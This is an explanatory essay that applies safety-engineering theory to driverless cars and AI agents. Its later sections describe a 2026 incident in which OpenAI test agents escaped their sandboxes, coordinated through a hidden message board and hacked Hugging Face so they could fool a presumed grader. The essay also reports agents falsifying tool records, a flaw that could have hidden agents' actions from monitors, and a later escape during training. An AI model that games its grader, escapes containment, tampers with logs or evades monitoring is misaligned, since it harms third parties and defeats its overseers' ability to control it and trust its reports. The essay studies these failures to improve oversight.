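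A second control loop failed over the next few days. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the following morning, when they met officials from several agencies. According to the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, they meant to rely on the full video to show it. Connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that it had seen only the first part of the video and had learned about the second movement from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash.

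Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report and paid $500,000. The investigating lawyers described staff as preoccupied with correcting press reports that the Cruise car had caused the crash. A human driver had indeed hit the woman first, but regulators needed to know what the Cruise car had done next, because every other car in the fleet could do the same.

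In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. Because the cars shared software, one update could remove the fault from the whole fleet, which is a great advantage over retraining thousands of drivers. But a shared fault also stays in every car until somebody reports it and the company fixes it, so an honest account in the first few days matters more than it would with a single bad driver. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

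### Crash rates and recalls since 2025

The best safety data on driverless cars come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, the company's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

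The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those from human drivers and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims. This outside support is only partly independent, because Waymo employees helped write the study. But an insurer has good reason to get such figures right, and Swiss Re's data on human drivers do not come from Waymo. American companies must also report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, which publishes the reports, so outsiders can check Waymo's count of crashes, although they depend on the company for the number of miles.

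I accept that Waymo's cars injured people considerably less often than human drivers did on the roads where they ran, because the gap is too large to be explained by modest errors in the estimates for human drivers. The figures do not establish the same for deaths. At the national death rate, we would expect human drivers to cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, which is far too few for a comparison.

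A low average can also hide a specific danger. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some had run into gates and chains at low speed. In October NHTSA began to investigate reports that Waymo cars were driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the cars kept doing this after Waymo updated the software to prevent it. Waymo issued another recall in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

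Waymo's overall injury figures could have stayed excellent throughout, because a car can pass many stopped school buses before a child steps out. Leveson's approach works better here than a crash rate because engineers can count violations of a constraint, such as "the car must stop for a school bus with its lights flashing", without waiting for an injury. Most of the feedback about violations came from outside the company, including from a school district with cameras on its buses.

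Another investigation concerns how cautiously a Waymo car was driving, rather than whether it broke a rule. In January 2026 the car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that in its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA asked whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's model can't be used to answer that question because it compares only reactions after the child appears.

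Driverless cars still depend on people working in remote offices. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a confirmation request to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were late, and cars stood still in junctions. The system worked well for single requests, but it became tightly coupled when one event affected the whole fleet. Human drivers have many faults, but they do not all depend on the same office for a reply.

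### How far the evidence goes

The evidence for faulty process models is strong because investigators could compare the recorded classifications with what was on the road. In Tempe, the company's simulation also showed that a better model would have prevented the crash. The evidence on missing feedback is nearly as strong, because documents and interviews record what regulators knew and when.

The loss of independent safeguards at Uber is also well documented. It is still a conjecture that cost pressure usually causes such losses in this industry, because nobody has published comparable histories of companies that kept two operators or left the manufacturer's automatic braking switched on. One prosecution shows that a moral crumple zone can occur, but how often is also unknown, and measuring it would require comparing many accidents, including those where companies were held responsible and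 operators were not.

Experiments support Bainbridge's claims about attention and takeover better than the Tempe crash does, because the operator in that crash was watching television. Her theory now needs testing on remote staff, who may each be responsible for several cars and see only the camera feeds. Companies could test it by inserting simulated requests for help into a normal shift and recording how quickly and how well staff respond after one hour and after six.

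## AI models and agents

An AI agent is a trained model that works through a task by sending commands to other programs, for example to search the web, edit a file or run code. It can do anything that these software tools allow. A travel company might give an agent access to an airline's booking system and a company credit card.

### Who controls an agent

Leveson's kind of control diagram fits an agent fairly well. At the lowest level, the model is the controller in a feedback loop. It receives a task, sends a command to a tool, reads the result and chooses its next command. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that AI can also be the thing people are trying to control.

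An agent's tools set the first limits on what it can do. A booking tool could refuse any payment above £2,000, regardless of the model's output. Developers also run agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should keep them away from other systems. Monitors are programs, often other AI models, that check what an agent does. Some also check its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Monitors alert operators, the staff who can stop an agent.

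Above the operators, the developer's managers decide what to train, which tests a model must pass and when to release it. Customers form another branch, because they choose the agent's tasks and tools. Outside evaluators test models and regulators make rules, but both depend heavily on what developers let them see. If the travel company's agent starts booking flights that nobody wants, the company will notice the bill and the developer may notice the commands, but a regulator will find out only if one of them reports it.

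### What is new

Nobody writes down most of what a trained model will do, whereas train doors follow a program that somebody wrote, even if the program is wrong. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, and it learns whatever earns the reward. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes an agent that had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

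Over one training run, OpenAI's agents probed the limits of their tools and network more and more often. This is a lot like Rasmussen's migration, with reward in place of cost and effort. The pressure came from the training itself, as it comes from the timetable on a ferry. The company measured the trend only when it looked back after an accident.

STPA is still useful when a system's behaviour is learned, because an analyst can list the commands that would be dangerous without knowing what might produce them. It has always had to deal with people, who also learn their jobs and depart from their instructions. However, reading the program will not reveal the flaw in a system that learned its behaviour, whereas it could have revealed the one in the Mars Polar Lander.

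An agent can also change whenever its developer releases a new model. A customer's experience with the old model may not apply to the new one, and the count of accident-free trials has to start again.

Agents can act faster than people can review what they do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examines an incident from July 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Someone who read one item every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 24 days to read them all. Much of the monitoring therefore has to be automatic, and Bainbridge's warnings about attention also apply to the people who supervise the monitoring system.

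Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if it can infer how the test works, much as a ferry crew may check the doors more carefully when an inspector is on board. In the July incident, many agents wrote at length about how the scoring program might evaluate them.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. It later found that their tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software its customers use.

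### Loss of control as a fault in a loop

Some AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean the sudden escape of a powerful system from a laboratory, while others mean a society slowly coming to depend on AI until people can no longer direct it. STAMP treats accidents as failures of control, so Barrett and colleagues used it to sort the possible causes of loss of control.

Their scheme follows a simple control loop and asks what could go wrong in each part when AI is involved. They demonstrate it on a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The categories below are theirs, but the examples are invented:

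| Part of the loop | How the agency could lose control |
|---|---|
| The controller's decision rules | The agent has learned to flag very few chats, because its trainers penalised false alarms |
| The controller's process model | The agent takes a new slang term for a weapon to mean a type of phone |
| The controlled process | People change how they write once they know about the monitoring |
| Actuators | The agent sends its warning to an office that has closed |
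| Sensors | The agent receives no messages from a newly popular app |
| Delays | The warning arrives after the attack |

In the second row, the unsafe control action is that the agent does not flag a chat about buying weapons. The agent is working as its developers trained it to, and its measurements are correct, but its process model is out of date. The analysts could require staff to read a random sample of unflagged chats each week and report new slang to the developers. If the analysts concluded only that the model made a mistake, they would probably ask for a more accurate model, which would go out of date in the same way.

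Barrett and colleagues present the work as an exploration with one demonstration, so it is not yet known whether people who use the scheme find more flaws than people who don't. They leave out some of the hardest cases, including groups of agents, systems that change their own training, and systems with no single controller. They also do not address alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what people want. The July incident involved both a group of agents and a failure of alignment.

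### When passing the tests stands in for safety

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, think that AI developers are repeating mistakes from older industries. The title adapts that of *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car safety. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance. A high benchmark score is a property of a component, like a valve's passing result on a bench test. Kroll and colleagues call such properties necessary but not enough to establish safety.

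One example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after new software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had argued to regulators that the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, but it worked differently in the new aircraft, and nobody told the pilots. Another example is the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Its operators and regulators trusted the design so much that they discounted the early incidents.

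Developers can miss a problem even when they are looking for it. One American healthcare model chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Its developers were worried about racial bias, but they did not see that less money was spent on Black patients for equally serious conditions. The model therefore underestimated how ill those patients were, and it could have been unfair even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

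Kroll and colleagues also criticise "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and documentation that nobody has shown to improve safety. Their warning that risk management can become an end in itself also applies to the methods they prefer. A company could commission an STPA report and cite it as evidence of safety while its engineers carried on as before. Such a report should be judged by what the company changed because of it.

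Their remedies include senior safety staff, honest reviews after near misses and rewards for persistent critics, whom they call curmudgeons. They reject the idea of risk "from AI" as such and scenarios about hypothetical future systems, because they think these distract people from how real systems cause harm. The July incident supports the first half of their position much better than the second.

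### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes with no internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the attack.

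OpenAI relied on sandboxes to isolate the agents, so it ran the tests without the protections that its customers' agents have. It already monitored chains of thought in many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. The sandboxes also shared a service that supplied software packages, and this one weak point defeated two kinds of isolation, because the agents used it both to communicate and to get out.

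The test partly explains why the agents attacked another company. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the test did not reward them for reporting that a task could not be done.

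According to METR, many agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that a scoring program would check how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this program so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. In Leveson's terms, the agents had a wrong process model of the people controlling them. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions, but it and METR agree that the agents were trying to get credit for work they had not done.

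### Who noticed, and when

There were several chances to stop the tests earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how important this was |
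| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the tests | On-call staff advised that the tests did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had broken down, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
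| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen passwords and keys | They realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |

The information existed by late May but did not reach the people who could have used it. The staff who responded in July saw a damaged service, repaired it and restarted the tests. By the next day, agents had built a new message board. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the whole incident mainly as a security problem. This was a serious mistake because, if agents look for security holes, somebody has to deal with the agents as well as repair the holes.

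The delays were much too long for agents working at this speed. They first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover this came more than eight days later. While staff investigated the alert, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, before anyone began to stop the tests.

### What OpenAI changed

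OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI has thus settled its response before an alarm goes off, as Leveson had recommended. The company has also strengthened its sandboxes, begun to clarify who can stop a run, and started to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken.

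OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, an advantage they won't have in a new one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the tests on 27 June.

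A later episode may show how well the new rules work. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, alleges that another agent got out of its sandbox during training on 20 September. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If these allegations, which no court has tested, are right, detection had improved greatly, but the response took four times as long as the new half-hour limit.

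### How much outsiders could see

METR's investigation is valuable because OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand full transcripts. But two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to use AI agents to read most of the material. OpenAI set the dates to investigate and could remove confidential information from the report. The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the earlier training. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

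METR also says that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions but not its conclusions. There is good outside evidence about what the agents did, but the account of how people at OpenAI missed the warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

Regulators had even less information. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators of more than 80. Anyone who relied on the public reports would probably have underestimated the number of incidents by about two-thirds, though not all of them were necessarily successful attacks. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a company's training data to see how often similar behaviour has occurred before.

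### Are AI developers normalising deviance?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the organisations building AI are prone to the same process that Vaughan found at NASA. They compare the *Challenger* disaster, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and identify four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Earlier example | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
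| Production pressure | NASA's delayed launch schedule | Rivalry between developers, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttle flights that survived O-ring damage | Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as signs of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island dealt with minor faults informally and did not report them | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that products came first |
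| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The main conclusion of this work is that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward unsafe practices, because the drift happens through those processes. NASA's reviews before each launch are an earlier example.

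Most of this evidence shows that the conditions for normalisation exist, but not that it is happening. Barkett and colleagues accept this, and admit that organisations learning under difficult conditions would also see resignations and revise their policies. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases cannot show how often the same mechanisms cause no harm.

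They propose a way to distinguish learning from normalising deviance. A company that is learning should change its safety policies when it gets new information about safety, while one that is normalising deviance should change them when its competitors act. Researchers could test this by comparing the dates of successive policy versions with the dates of incidents and rival releases.

Suppose a developer promises to stop training whenever its safeguards are inadequate, then withdraws the promise, explaining that its rivals would carry on without it. By this test the change counts as normalisation, because competition prompted it. Yet the developer's reasoning might be sound, since if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, leaving nobody safer. The test can identify why a policy changed, but not whether the change was wise. It would be more worrying if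 the developer then weakened the policy again and defended each version by comparing it only with the one before.

The Hugging Face incident partly fits the theory of normalisation. On 27 June, staff saw agents misusing a shared service and decided that the tests could continue, which looks like accepting a deviation. But Vaughan described people who saw the same damage many times and formally approved it. The warnings at OpenAI came within about two months, and different people saw different parts of them. Structural secrecy describes this better than normalisation does. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. This is better evidence for Barkett and colleagues' argument, because it suggests that inadequate containment had become ordinary practice in the industry.

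### The pauses of 2026

Commercial pressure does not always stop an AI company from pausing training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, at significant cost. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

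OpenAI stopped training frontier models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and it repaired the previously unknown weaknesses they found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it also barred internet access before training resumed.

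Both pauses followed new information about safety, so they count as learning under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose. The August pause is weak evidence against drift, however, because organisations often stop and reform after a serious accident. NASA did so after *Challenger* and still lost *Columbia*. The September pause is stronger evidence, since it followed a much smaller incident. But two pauses within a few months cannot show whether the company is drifting, because drift took years at NASA and Alaska Airlines. The evidence against drift would be stronger if the company still stopped training after its tenth small incident.

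### Where the analogy may fail

Sceptics can object that engineers in older industries know what they are trying to prevent, such as a reactor overheating or a train door opening between stations. Nobody can write a similar list for a model that answers medical questions, writes code and comforts lonely people. Barkett and colleagues concede that an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but that it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in a model is a warning or normal. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether their framework would work for systems far more capable than today's.

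This objection holds for some harms but not others. A constraint that separates good medical advice from bad in every case is hard to state, but one that forbids an agent under test from sending anything outside its sandbox is easy to state. The agents in July broke the sandbox constraint long before they reached Hugging Face. The older methods should therefore work best for containing agents and worst for judging what models tell people.

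A deeper objection is that boilers and ferries do not try to defeat their safeguards. People sometimes do, and Leveson's model allows for managers who ignore constraints. But the usual arguments for having several barriers assume that the barriers fail by chance. On that assumption, three barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts all fail together only once in a million. An agent that is searching for a way through doesn't need them to fail together, because it can get past one barrier, keep what it has gained and start on the next. On average it needs only

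$$100 + 100 + 100 = 300$$

attempts. The agents in July also shared what they found, so one agent's success helped hundreds of others. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared service, it removed the message board, but it did not retrain the model, which may have kept the habit of looking for one.

Redundancy among agents, such as having one agent report another, is unreliable for a related reason. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the July attack began, over 90% joined in. Many of them were copies of the same model, so their decisions were far from independent. A few agents did refuse to take part or tried to interfere.

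An agent can also interfere with the measurements used to control it. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false records of what an agent's tools had done. These were small trials, and the transcripts showed the preparations for them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the final logs that its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. In either case, tampering by the system being controlled is a new problem for feedback control, unlike familiar errors such as a misplaced thermometer.

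Investigators could read the agents' reasoning, an advantage no ferry company has had. METR found no sign that agents were trying to falsify their chains of thought, even when they were trying to falsify other records. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on those chains of thought, so the agents have had little incentive to disguise them. This advantage could disappear if developers changed their training methods or if agents found a way round the monitors. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

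Computer security is a better model for this part of the problem than accident prevention, because security engineers assume that someone is looking for a way in. OpenAI took this approach in September when it had agents attack its own defences. The company reported that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This claim covers the agents OpenAI had at the time, so the company would have to repeat the exercise with each more capable model.
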